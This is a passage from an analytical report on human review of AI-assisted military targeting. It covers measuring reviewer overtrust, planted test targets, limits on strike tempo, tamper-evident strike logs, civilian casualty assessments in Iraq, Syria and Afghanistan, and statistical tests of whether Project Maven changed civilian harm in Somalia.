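A low rejection rate can show that reviewers are missing errors, if monitors know how often the software is wrong, but a high rate cannot show that review is working. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. If reviewers reject only 20, at least 80 wrong ones get through, whichever 20 they choose. If they reject 100 at random, they will catch about 10 wrong ones and let about 90 through.

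People who follow a machine's advice may sincerely give their own reasons for a decision. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advice on ethical decisions in the military, found that no participant with a robot adviser mentioned following it blindly. Those who followed its advice gave their own reasons, such as that fewer people would die. Such answers cannot show what a person would have decided without the advice.

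Having reviewers write down a judgement before they see the AI's label would be more informative. Monitors could then count how often the label changes a reviewer's judgement, as the experiments did. Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring a period of deliberation before the advice appears. They cite a study in which such measures reduced overtrust in AI, although its participants were planning healthy meals rather than reviewing strikes.

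**Agreement between reviewers.** A second reviewer is useful only if the two reviewers work separately. The Modern War Institute describes NASA experiments in which some flight crews used electronic checklists with automated cues and others used paper. When the cues were wrong, the crews with electronic checklists followed them more often and talked less with one another before acting. A second reviewer may therefore add little protection if both reviewers see the same recommendation.

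Raw agreement is also a poor measure when reviewers approve nearly everything. Two people who each approve 95% of targets at random will agree 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the two reviewers agree on 91% of targets, kappa is only about 0.05, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

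**Planted false targets.** Testers can slip files with known errors into the queue, such as a clinic labelled as an arms depot, and count how many the reviewers catch. Airport security services similarly insert images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. An article in *JUSTICE*, a legal journal, recommends simulations that teach commanders to recognise anomalies in a system's behaviour. Planted files would test this skill during ordinary work, when reviewers are tired and not expecting an exercise.

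This is the best of the five measures because the testers know the right answer. It also allows a rough estimate of the real errors that got through. If reviewers catch a share *d* of the planted errors and find *f* real ones, then

real errors missed ≈ *f* × (1 − *d*) ÷ *d*

If the people who approve strikes catch 80% of planted errors and find 40 real ones, they have missed about 10 real errors. This estimate is too low if the planted errors are easier to spot than the real ones, so testers should copy them from past mistakes. Testers also need to include targets known to be valid, as in tests of the software.

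A small number of planted errors gives only a rough estimate of one reviewer's detection rate. A reviewer who catches 18 of 20 could plausibly have a true rate from 68% to 99%, while a team that catches 180 of 200 probably has a rate between 85% and 94%. Team results are therefore more useful, and they give individuals less reason to cheat.

A target planted to test a reviewer could reach a pilot. The software must block every planted file from strike planning without relying on the reviewer, and it should reveal the test as soon as the reviewer has decided. A unit that cannot guarantee this should run the tests on a separate copy of the system.

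None of the five measures covers options that reviewers never see. War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes automation bias, in which a commander gives too much weight to one visible option, from workflows in which other options never appear. A screen might offer three aircraft with large bombs and leave out waiting until the building is empty. Monitors can check for missing options by asking planners who have not seen the screen to list the options for a sample of targets.

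### Review time and a cap on tempo

Suppose ten reviewers are on duty throughout a 24-hour day. Together they have 240 person-hours, or 14,400 minutes:

minutes per target = (reviewers on duty × 24 × 60) ÷ targets per day

Ten reviewers on duty around the clock would have an average of 14.4 minutes per target to review 1,000 targets in a day, roughly the number American forces struck on the first day in Iran. Ten is an assumption, and keeping that many on duty takes 30 people working eight-hour shifts. If two people review each target separately, each has 7.2 minutes. If breaks and handovers also take up a quarter of every shift, that falls to 5.4 minutes. At 20 seconds per target, one person could approve all 1,000 in under six hours.

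Even with 14.4 minutes per target, a reviewer might spend ten comparing a record with a recent image, which leaves little time to consider the casualty estimate or the choice of weapon. Targets also arrive unevenly. If 200 arrive in one hour and are split between ten reviewers, each reviewer has three minutes per target.

Responsible Statecraft overstates the problem when it concludes that people cannot verify enough targets for 1,000 strikes a day. If each target takes one hour of reviewers' time in total, 1,000 targets need about 42 reviewers on duty at all times, or 125 people in three shifts. A large military could find that many, and it can review fixed targets weeks before a war. But a military that has neither hired the reviewers nor reviewed targets in advance cannot properly check 1,000 in a day.

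A cap on tempo would bar commanders from approving more targets per day than their reviewers can check. With ten reviewers on duty around the clock and an hour per target, the limit would be 240. Witnesses raised the underlying problem with Congress in September, warning that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

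The law of war offers some support for a cap, because the number of targets attackers take on partly determines how much verification is feasible. If a commander chooses to approve 1,000 targets in a day without an urgent need, lack of time is a weak excuse for not checking them.

Shereshevsky gives another reason for limits that applies even if every target is lawful. A traditional process might find 100 targets in a year, while an AI system could produce 50 in a day. Armies have often left lawful targets alone, partly because they lacked the capacity to attack them all, and AI removes some of that restraint. Shereshevsky's own suggestion is stricter proportionality rules for AI-assisted strikes, such as a presumption that a strike is illegal if civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold. Shereshevsky acknowledges that the argument is theoretical, and it is unclear whether armies without these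 systems would cause much less destruction.

There are serious objections to a cap. People can die if approval is delayed when an enemy launcher is about to fire. A single limit would also apply equally to an isolated radar station and an apartment block, although the apartment block needs far more scrutiny. Staff could get around the limit by counting six buildings as one target, and an enemy who knew the limit could set out decoys to use it up. A cap also wouldn't guarantee careful work, because a reviewer with a full hour can still approve everything.

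Limiting each reviewer's workload would meet most of these objections better than a fixed ceiling on strikes. Commanders could attack more targets if they trained more reviewers or started reviews earlier. Difficult targets would count for more towards the limit than simple ones, and strikes against an immediate threat could go ahead with a review afterwards. The hardest part is setting the limit. A unit could plant equally difficult false targets on quiet days and busy days, then lower the limit if its reviewers catch fewer of them on busy days.

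## Recording AI use and finding out who was killed

Monitors can limit reviewers' workload only if software records how long each reviewer spends on a target. Investigators need the same record when a strike goes wrong, and must also find out who it killed. After an American strike in Iraq in 2024, the military eventually acknowledged a civilian's death but could not say whether AI had helped choose the target.

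### The death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

Shortly after midnight on 3 February 2024, American aircraft began striking more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in response to a drone attack that had killed three US troops in Jordan. One strike, in the Iraqi town of al-Qaim, destroyed a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing near it. Later that month Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, said Project Maven's algorithms had helped identify the night's targets, according to The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026).

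In a report on 31 December 2024, the military accepted that it had probably killed two civilians that night. Airwars' *Civilian Casualties* points out that the report did not distinguish between Iraq and Syria. A month later, a US Air Force general sent al-Rawi's family a two-line letter of condolence.

*The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (Airwars, 2026) quotes two answers that Central Command gave when Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI was the source of the error. A spokesperson first said that an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", then said that Central Command had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was one of those Moore had described.

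If the files don't record AI use, investigators will find no sign of it even when a strike began with an AI detection, so the lack of any sign is very weak evidence that AI wasn't used. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American civilian harm assessments and found none that examined the technology used to choose the target.

Jessica Dorsey, the legal scholar, told The Independent that the answer implied the military was not keeping a record of its targeting assessments. That inference may be too strong. Central Command presumably had some record of the analysts' vetting and the casualty estimate, since it also said it had found no errors in either. The files may show what analysts decided but not where their leads came from. The spokesperson may also not have searched thoroughly.

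AI's role in al-Rawi's death is therefore unknown. Airwars suggests he may be the first civilian whom a military has acknowledged killing in an AI-assisted strike, but no public evidence links Maven to this car. Maven could also have correctly identified a militia target, and the error could have come later, when nobody noticed a bystander.

### What a strike log must hold

American strike files already contain intelligence about the target, the estimate of civilian casualties, the steps taken to reduce them, video, and the chat messages of the people running the strike (Khan 2021, *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes*). To reconstruct an AI-assisted strike, investigators also need to know what the software contributed. SureCloud's *Auditable AI Decisions*, a software vendor's guide for businesses, says nobody can tell from a complex model exactly why it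 produced a given output, so it recommends logging the model's inputs, version and confidence scores, and any human review. A strike log needs several entries beyond these.

| Entry | What investigators can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Each image, report and database record used, with its version and date | Whether the information was already out of date |
| The name, version and settings of each model | Whether an update introduced the error, and which other strikes it may have affected |
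| The model's full output and confidence score | Whether the model was wrong or people misread a correct output |
| A copy of what the operator's screen displayed | Whether a warning appeared, and how easy it was to miss |
| Each change to the label, aimpoint or weapon, with a name and time | Where an error entered or somebody removed a correct detail |
| Each approval, rejection and override, with a reason | Who decided, and how long they took |
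| Sensor video and crew messages, from well before the strike to well after it | Who was visible, and whether anyone mentioned them |

The copy of the screen matters because investigators often have a better view than the crew. In November 2015, American forces in Ramadi, Iraq, saw a man dragging an "unknown heavy object" into a building and struck it. Analysts who later watched the grainy footage on a 62-inch high-definition television realised the object was a child. If the log held only the original video, investigators might blame the crew for missing something that the crew's screens could not show clearly.

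The log should also store the model's output, since running the model again may not reproduce it. A language model can give different answers to the same question, and the vendor may have withdrawn the version that was used. Access can also end suddenly, as when the Pentagon ordered Claude removed from its systems in 2026.

Investigators would learn little from a single box marked "AI used" once most targets pass through Maven. They need to know whether the software found the site, ranked it, summarised its folder or suggested the weapon. Each of these functions should have its own entry, and staff should have to record "no AI" where none was used. If staff can leave an entry blank, investigators will face the same problem as in al-Rawi's case, because they won't know whether nobody used AI or nobody recorded it.

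Information about AI use is easily lost as a target moves between offices. Suppose a vision model marks a warehouse in January, an analyst mentions the warehouse in a report in February, and a planner nominates it in March, citing only the report. The strike file will then describe the warehouse as an ordinary lead from a human analyst. Airwars reports that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over much of Project Maven, has a standard label for AI-generated intelligence products. The label would solve much of the problem if software automatically copied it into every later document.

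Allies also need access to records of AI use. In 2015, Dutch aircraft bombed a car-bomb factory in Hawija in a strike that American staff had planned. The Cove, an Australian Army website, warns that Australian commanders must take responsibility for AI-derived recommendations that they cannot fully audit. A military is in the best position to demand these records before it buys a system. The IAPS policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems* proposes making monitorability a standard in military purchasing.

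### Protecting the log

Militaries have lost evidence in mundane ways. RAND's *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (2022) describes American commands keeping data on civilian casualties in separate spreadsheets. In one case, the battle damage assessment was on a classified network that the responsible officials could not open. In another, the military had replaced its tool for storing video, and an official had to fly to another country to watch the footage. One officer told the researchers that "data is missing, but I can't tell you how much". Khan also found units that had not preserved video as the rules required.

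The software should therefore write the log automatically and immediately copy it to a second command, in a format that other programs can open. Video would take up little storage. An hour at 5 megabits per second is 2.25 gigabytes, so an hour for each of 1,000 strikes would fit on a single large hard drive. Sending the video from aircraft with poor connections is harder than storing it, and some of it may have to wait until they land.

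Copies protect a log from loss but not from somebody who wants to change it. One defence is to give each entry a digital fingerprint, a short code that a program calculates from the entry's contents and from the fingerprint before it:

fingerprintₙ = *H*(entryₙ, fingerprintₙ₋₁)

*H* is a hash function, which produces a completely different fingerprint if even one character of its input changes. Suppose an officer alters entry 40 of 1,000 after a strike, changing a review time from 20 seconds to 20 minutes. Fingerprint 40 and the 960 that follow will no longer match. An officer who controlled the whole log could recalculate them all, so the system should send the latest fingerprint to an outside office, such as an inspector general, every few minutes. The office can then detect tampering without seeing any secrets, because nobody can work out the entries from the fingerprint.

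Fingerprints cannot reveal what nobody recorded. An analyst who captured strike imagery told Khan that superior officers would often tell camera operators to look elsewhere when they knew they had hit a bad target. Requiring the camera to stay on the site for a set time, with a logged reason for any exception, would at least make such an order visible.

### Battle damage assessment and civilian harm assessment

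Even a complete log of what the attackers knew and did may not show who died. American forces make two kinds of assessment after a strike, and only one is meant to establish who was killed.

Battle damage assessment has three stages. For the suspected missile compound at the edge of a town, analysts would first establish whether the weapon hit the intended building and how much damage it did. They would then judge whether the enemy could still store missiles there. In the third stage, which Cohen found missing after Minab, they would work out how the loss affected the enemy's whole missile force.

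An assessment of this kind can record a strike as a success when it killed many civilians. In July 2016, an American task force bombed three sites near the Syrian hamlet of Tokhar that it believed were Islamic State staging areas, and reported killing 85 fighters. The buildings were houses where villagers were sheltering from the fighting. Khan found that more than 120 civilians had died, while the military accepted at most 24 after its own investigation.

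The civilian harm assessment, which is meant to count the dead and injured, normally starts with a report, often from a journalist, an aid organisation or social media. Assessors check that the report gives a specific enough place and a time within a 48-hour window, then search the logs for a matching strike. If they find one, they review the video and other records and decide whether the report is "credible", which officially means that the strike more likely than not harmed civilians.

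When the military rejects a report of civilian harm, it usually does so before anyone watches a video. In the 1,311 assessments Khan obtained, the military accepted 216 reports as credible. It rejected about a quarter of the others because they lacked detail, and more than half because it found either no matching strike or too many possible ones. The strike logs were often incomplete or wrong, and the military frequently knew it.

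In January 2017, people reported online that a strike had hit a funeral in the al-Shifaa district of Mosul. An officer searched for strikes near the closest cemetery, found none and closed the case. Muslims rarely hold funerals at cemeteries, and the strike had killed 11 mourners sitting outside the dead man's family home. A call to almost anyone in the neighbourhood could have corrected the mistake.

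Commanders can order a fuller investigation if they want to know why civilians died. McNerney, Tarini and colleagues (2022) explain in *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* that an assessment establishes what happened, while an investigation can establish why. Assessors recommended full investigations in fewer than 12% of the credible cases in Khan's files.

### People the camera cannot see

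Aerial cameras mostly show roofs, streets and courtyards, so they miss people indoors, under trees or beneath the tarpaulins that shade market stalls. Neighbours often gathered in one house for safety, but some American assessments took empty streets as evidence that civilians had left, assuming that people run out of their homes when they hear aircraft. Analysts sometimes scanned an area for as little as 11 seconds before deciding that no civilians were there.

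People who can't be seen before a strike usually can't be seen afterwards either, because they are under the rubble. Smoke hides the site for the first minutes. Rescuers often wait in case of a second strike, and the drone may have left by the time they carry out the bodies. In January 2017, a strike destroyed three homes in the Zerai district of Mosul and killed 16 civilians. The military had 82 seconds of footage from after the strike, saw no dead civilians in it and rejected the report of civilian deaths. It acknowledged the deaths in September 2020, after years of inquiries from The New York Times.

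The same problem also distorts the counts that the military accepts. In June 2016, an American strike on a motorcyclist near Mosul University killed five civilians and wounded four. The dead included a man at a covered fruit stall, another under the awning of an ice-cream shop and a third in a courtyard full of trees. The military reported only two injured civilians, both of whom had appeared in the video before the strike.

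Longer recording would help, though aircraft were scarce during the battles for Mosul and Raqqa. Witnesses can report details that cameras can't record, such as how many people slept in a basement, yet investigators interviewed witnesses or survivors in only two of the 1,311 cases. Central Command's spokesperson explained that investigators might be unable to visit sites or question people in hostile territory. That is a good reason not to send an investigator to a city under Islamic State control, but a weaker one for not telephoning survivors or not visiting after friendly forces have captured the city.

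### The standard of proof

McNerney and colleagues found that the military required stronger evidence in practice than its stated standard of "more likely than not". In April 2015, a strike on an electrical substation in Mosul killed at least 18 civilians. A witness correctly said that three bombs had hit the substation, but the military disagreed about when the third bomb had landed and whether it had exploded. It rejected the report because of these "discrepancies", then accepted it after Khan's team had visited the site.

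The official standard can produce a badly wrong total even when assessors apply it faithfully. Suppose there are 100 reports of one death each, and the evidence gives each report a 40% chance of being true. About 40 people have probably died, but the official count is zero because every report falls short of 50%. If each report had a 60% chance, the official count would be 100 and the likely number about 60. Assessors could therefore count too many deaths or too few, but those who rely on aerial video will usually count too few because their evidence of deaths is weak.

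McNerney and colleagues recommend publishing a range of estimates instead. In the first example, the military might report no confirmed deaths and about 40 probable ones. A threshold is still useful for deciding whether to compensate a particular family, but it is a poor way to estimate how many people a campaign has killed.

Commands also had a conflict of interest, because they often assessed strikes they had approved. One special operations unit dismissed a report of up to nine deaths near Raqqa in a single paragraph, saying it had reviewed its strikes and found no evidence.

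### Counting the dead in Raqqa

US-backed forces captured the Syrian city of Raqqa from the Islamic State between June and October 2017, supported by air strikes and artillery from the US-led coalition. Official and independent counts of civilian deaths there differed about tenfold.

| Count | Civilians killed by the coalition | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition, April 2019 | 159 | Strike records and other military information, without site investigations |
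| Coalition, later total | 178 | Further assessments of the same kind |
| Airwars, October 2017 | At least 1,300 | Remote monitoring of local reports |
| Amnesty International and Airwars, April 2019 | More than 1,600 | Local reports, site visits, interviews and satellite images |
| Names that Amnesty verified in Raqqa | 641 | Researchers confirmed each name on the ground |

Airwars' *At least 1,600 civilians died in US-led Coalition actions at Raqqa* (2019) describes how the independent count worked. Amnesty's researchers spent about two months in the city, examined more than 200 strike sites and interviewed more than 400 witnesses and survivors. More than 3,000 volunteers used satellite images to work out when each of about 11,000 buildings was destroyed. Airwars added the 429 incidents it had tracked from abroad. The researchers then matched the two sets of evidence by victims' names to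 avoid counting anyone twice.

An air strike on 25 September 2017 shows how the methods diverged. It brought down a five-storey building where four families were sheltering in the basement. Amnesty and Airwars counted at least 32 dead, including 20 children. The coalition judged the report not credible.

The figure of 1,600 is less certain than the 641 verified names. The researchers had names for only a little over 1,000 of the victims. Islamic State snipers and mines were also killing civilians, and a survivor sheltering in a cellar may not know who fired a shell. But the 641 names alone are four times the 159 deaths the coalition had admitted, so uncertainty about the other deaths cannot explain why the coalition's count was so much lower.

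The coalition replied that Amnesty had sent it 86 allegations. It had already assessed 43 of them, accepting some and rejecting others because they didn't match its strike records, and it wanted more information about the other 43. The request was reasonable, but it left the investigating to people without access to the strike logs.

Later American research confirms that the official count was too low. Baldor, reporting for the Associated Press on a RAND study of the battle, writes that the coalition counted 38 incidents with 240 casualties, 178 of them fatal, and that outside groups had verified about 774 deaths. *Civilian Casualties*, a reprint of RAND's own article by the Syrian activist group Raqqa Is Being Slaughtered Silently, gives 744, so one of the figures is probably a typing error. Military Times' *Pentagon policies don't do enough to prevent harm to civilians* (2022) reports that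 RAND did not accuse the coalition of breaking the law of war and mainly blamed conditions in the city and poor intelligence.

### The Kabul drone strike

On 29 August 2021, an American drone destroyed a car in Kabul. Officials said the car had been carrying bombs. The strike killed the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an aid organisation, and nine members of his family.

The military had watched Ahmadi drive around the city and load the car. An official told the later military investigation that he loaded it "carefully" and "gingerly" (quoted in Airwars, 2023). A large explosion after the missile hit seemed to confirm that there were bombs inside. Staff saw each new detail as support for the theory they already had, as happened with the supposed explosives factory north of Raqqa.

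Reporters from The New York Times found that Ahmadi's normal work was running errands across Kabul and collecting water for distributing aid, which explained the stops and the careful loading. Their investigation overturned the official account, and the Pentagon admitted its mistake within a month of the strike. Military officials later concluded that the second explosion had probably come from a propane or gas tank, and noted that trees and the roof over part of the courtyard had limited what the drone could see.

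More drone footage might not have helped, because the existing footage was largely accurate and the military had misunderstood it. The military did not know that this was an ordinary working day, and Ahmadi's colleagues could have told them.

A similar reversal followed in Syria. On 3 May 2023, the US military announced that it had targeted a senior al-Qaeda leader. The same day, the White Helmets, a Syrian rescue organisation, said the dead man was a farmer, Lutfi Hassan Masto, who was 60 and had been with his sheep when the missile hit. It took over a month for an American official to admit that the military was no longer confident it had killed an al-Qaeda leader.

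Outsiders have also been a major source for the official count. McNerney and colleagues cite a Joint Staff review which found that external reports were the source for 58% of the civilian casualties the Pentagon identified from 2015 to 2017. Khan found that official death tolls roughly matched outside ones when journalists or aid organisations had already investigated on the ground. In other cases the military accepted, Khan's team found nearly twice as many deaths as the military had.

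### How casualty recorders grade evidence

Airwars is one of several organisations that record civilian deaths independently. Its researchers collect local news, social media posts, photographs and official statements about an incident, try to work out where it happened, and list the victims' names. They give a minimum and maximum number of civilian deaths and grade the evidence.

In Airwars' *Civilian Casualties* (2024), a record of a death in Gaza, the grade "Fair" means that two or more credible sources reported the harm and that a warring party was likely or confirmed to have been active nearby. Researchers had also matched the victim's name with an identity number from the health ministry. Airwars reserves its top grade, "Confirmed", for cases in which a particular party has accepted responsibility. A death with many witnesses can therefore remain at "Fair" for as long as the military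 denies responsibility.

The al-Qaim record shows how Airwars handles conflicting evidence. Most sources described al-Rawi as a civilian, but one Facebook post listed him among a militia brigade's dead. Airwars therefore counted him in its maximum of three civilian deaths but not in its minimum of one. The US military later accepted that he was a civilian, so a reader who used only the minimums would have missed him.

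Airwars graded the incident less cautiously. By February 2025, it had marked the harm in al-Qaim as "Confirmed", although the United States had admitted two deaths in its public report without naming the country. The military later acknowledged al-Rawi's death, which supported the grade.

Airwars also makes ordinary mistakes. It lists the al-Qaim strikes as happening between 4:00 and 4:30 p.m. local time, but that was the time on the US east coast, when it was midnight in Iraq. Its article about al-Rawi says the earlier attack in Jordan killed contractors, while The Independent, its partner in the investigation, says it killed troops. The wrong time is the more serious mistake because assessors use times to match reports to strikes.

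It can be harder to establish who was responsible for a death than who died. In August 2021, security forces in Iraqi Kurdistan found the bodies of two tourists in a battered car, in an area where Turkey was fighting the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK). In *Investigation suggests a PKK bomb, rather than the Turkish military*, written for Airwars, Gnych and Vella (2022) concluded that the PKK may have killed them. If it did, anyone who assumed that Turkey was responsible for every such death in the area would have blamed the wrong side.

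Recorders could resolve more of these cases if militaries published where and when they struck. The Dutch defence ministry has released a database of every weapon its F-16s used against the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. Researchers can compare it with the places and dates of reported deaths, and a mismatch may expose a mistake in either record.

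## Measuring whether AI changes the rate of civilian harm

Good records of strikes and deaths could show whether strikes that use AI harm civilians more or less often than strikes that don't. Vendors say AI makes attacks more accurate, and critics say it makes them deadlier. So far, neither side has had the data to prove its claim.

### What a fair comparison needs

Researchers would need a count of all strikes, a count of those that harmed civilians, and a record of which strikes used AI. The strikes with and without AI would also need to have taken place under similar conditions.

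The count of harm has to be equally thorough in both groups. Suppose the true share of strikes that harm civilians doubles from 1% to 2% after a unit adopts AI. If the faster pace leaves investigators less time, they might discover only 20% of the harmful strikes, down from 40%. The recorded rate would then be 0.4% in both periods, and the unit would conclude that the rate had not changed.

Without a record of which strikes used AI, researchers can only compare the period before the software arrived with the period after. This dilutes any effect if only some of the later strikes used AI. For example, if AI doubled the risk of civilian harm in a strike from 14% to 28%, but the unit used it in only one strike in five, the overall rate would rise to about 17%.

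Differences in conditions can even reverse the result. In this invented example, AI doubles the share of harmful strikes both in open country and in towns:

| | Open country | Towns | All strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 2 of 200 (1%) | 80 of 800 (10%) | 82 of 1,000 (8.2%) |
| With AI | 16 of 800 (2%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 56 of 1,000 (5.6%) |

The AI group looks safer overall because most of its strikes hit open country, so researchers who had only the last column would reach the wrong conclusion.

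A military could get a much fairer comparison by giving new software to some units a few months before others and choosing at random which go first. Units with and without it would be fighting in the same war under the same rules. Commanders may object to withholding a useful tool, but installation and training take time, so some units will have to wait anyway. It is probably too late to do this for the war in Iran, because almost every American strike there involved Maven, leaving few strikes without it for comparison.

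### Somalia after Project Maven

On 18 November 2026, The Intercept and Airwars published *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), which analyses an earlier and much smaller campaign of American strikes in Somalia, mostly against the armed group al-Shabaab. Project Maven's image-recognition models reached an airbase used by US special forces there in December 2017, according to the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. Shabibi compared Airwars' records from the two years before the models arrived with those from the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures, and the deaths per strike and the last column are calculated from them.

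| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | At least 1.4 times |

Most of the increase in deaths reflects the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. Of the 54 additional deaths, about 35 reflect the extra strikes and 19 the higher death toll per strike.

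Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, but does not claim that Maven caused the increase. In *Maven's dawn*, Airwars' version of the article, Shabibi notes that it is still secret which strikes used Maven. Shabibi calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions.

Even the higher rate per strike could be due to chance. One in seven of 64 strikes is about 9, and one in five of 153 is about 31. If the underlying risk had stayed the same, a gap at least this large would appear roughly a quarter of the time.

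Civilian deaths are a less stable measure than harmful strikes, because a few strikes can cause most of the deaths. *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (Airwars, 2026) describes two American attacks in Yemen in 2025. A single attack on that scale in Somalia would have nearly doubled the total civilian deaths there for the two years after Maven arrived. Researchers should therefore count harmful strikes as well as deaths.

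### Other explanations for the increase

The rules for strikes in Somalia changed nine months before Maven arrived. In March 2017, President Trump reportedly designated parts of the country "areas of active hostilities", which removed a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians (The Intercept, 2020). Shabibi also mentions that officers lower in the chain of command could now approve strikes, and that the military made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the risk each one posed to civilians.

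The number of strikes was already rising steeply. Defense One's *The Hidden Damage of Trump’s Secret War in Somalia* (2019) cites counts by New America, a Washington research institute, of 13 strikes and ground raids in 2016, 38 in 2017, 47 in 2018 and 55 in 2019 by October. The sharpest increase was between 2016 and 2017, and Maven was not in use until December 2017. Amnesty International (2019) also found that the annual rate of air strikes had tripled since April 2017.

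Officials at US Africa Command (AFRICOM), which runs these operations, attributed this to Somali forces, which they said had become more capable and were using information from their raids to develop more targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (2019). Maven may have contributed too, since its purpose was to find more targets and speed up strikes, but the counts show no jump when it arrived.

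The two years before Maven therefore combine about 15 months under the stricter rules with about nine under the looser ones. A fairer comparison would start in April 2017 and compare the last months without Maven to the first months with it. Airwars has the dates needed for this, but only a few dozen strikes took place in those months before Maven.

The way researchers counted also changed. Airwars took over the Somalia records from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism in spring 2019, spent nine months reviewing them, and found significantly more reported civilian harm than before. The review went back to 2007, so it should have raised the count for both periods. But witnesses and web pages from 2016 were probably harder to find by then than those from 2019.

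Some of the reported deaths rest on weak evidence. The minimums for the two periods add up to 104, but an archived Airwars page, *US Forces in Somalia*, gives a minimum of 91 well-supported civilian deaths for the whole campaign since 2007. Unless Airwars has since upgraded some cases, the comparison must include less certain reports, such as those with a single source. It can also be unclear who carried out a strike. According to an article on Hiiraan Online, a Somali news site, the vague term "international partners" could mean several countries besides the United States.

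Other counts are much lower. In August 2019, New America's *The U.S. Counterterrorism Air War in Somalia Hits All-Time Strike Peak* found no reports of civilian casualties from that year's first 50 strikes. The US military has admitted only five civilian deaths in Somalia since 2007. These counts may be low mainly because there was so little investigation, but they show that the result depends heavily on who is counting.

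The Somalia figures are therefore poor evidence of whether AI made strikes more dangerous, because looser rules could just as easily have hidden a benefit as created the appearance of harm. A similar study of the present campaign would be even harder. According to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026), AFRICOM had reported at least 104 strikes in 2026 by the end of November, but it stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025.

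### The claim that AI makes strikes more precise

24/7 Wall St.'s *Palantir CEO* quotes Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, as saying in March 2026 that the United States can now target "more precisely, more accurately, more quickly". In November, TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) described the company's focus on civilian protection. A spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war.

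The public figures are mostly evidence that AI makes targeting faster. CSIS credits Maven with a tenfold increase in the number of targets the military can strike in a day, and cites an anonymous official who said that language models make targeting another five times faster. *Measuring the Machines that Kill*, an essay by the commentator Van Roo, says a senior targeting officer can process 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it. Staff could use the time saved to check each target more carefully, which could protect civilians, or to approve more targets with the same amount of checking.

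"Precise" can mean that a weapon lands where someone aimed it, that software labels an object correctly, or that a strike harms only fighters. A strike can meet either of the first two standards and still kill civilians, as at Minab, where the missiles hit the building on the target list.

A 2019 strike in Syria shows the problem with relying on correct labels. During the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A farm labourer named Barakat later told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The friends died and Barakat lost an arm. The military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but if Barakat's account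 is true, that detection led the commander to attack civilians by mistake.

Israel has used a different standard for the Gospel, its system for recommending targets. RUSI reports that the Israeli military's goal is a "complete match" between the system's recommendation and a human analyst's. This measures agreement rather than harm, and the system and the analyst can both pick the same wrong target. Project Ploughshares' *AI targeting in Gaza and beyond* describes an Israeli operation in which the Gospel was supposed to minimise civilian casualties. About 243 Palestinians died, and Israel said more than 100 of them were Hamas operatives. These figures don't show how many would have died without the system.

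The best argument that AI could reduce harm comes from CNA's research on past incidents, which looked for errors that software might prevent. CNA (2022) presents this work as a first step towards using AI to protect civilians and did not measure the effect of any system in use. One commentator, Van Roo, estimates that a language model improves targeting accuracy by 5–8%. In a second essay, *V-2 Rockets, Teslas, and Iran*, Van Roo argues that refusing to measure whether AI could prevent another Minab also leads to deaths, which is a good argument for collecting the data whatever the result.

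Maven's developers may have had little reason to collect data on civilian harm. An Inside Story review of Manson's book concludes that they mainly wanted to save soldiers' lives and don't seem to have paid much attention to civilian casualties.

### How many strikes researchers need

Suppose a unit carries out 300 strikes with a new system and learns of no wrongful ones. If the true risk is *p* per strike, the chance of seeing none in *n* strikes is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the rule of three:

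highest plausible rate ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

A unit with no wrongful strikes in 300 can be 95% confident that its true rate is no higher than about 1%, but its clean record does not show that the rate is lower than that. By the same calculation, the 50 strikes without a reported casualty in New America's data are consistent with a rate of up to 6%.

Drug researchers use the same rule for side effects that nobody has observed. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of an inhaled painkiller, planned to include 1,250 patients. If none of them developed liver problems, the true rate could still be as high as 2.4 per 1,000. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a report of no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. If a military discovers only one in five wrongful strikes and has found none among 300 strikes, the true rate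 could be as high as 5%.

Comparing two groups takes far more strikes. Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist and want at least an 80% chance of detecting one that does, which they call 80% power. The number of strikes needed in each group is then about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

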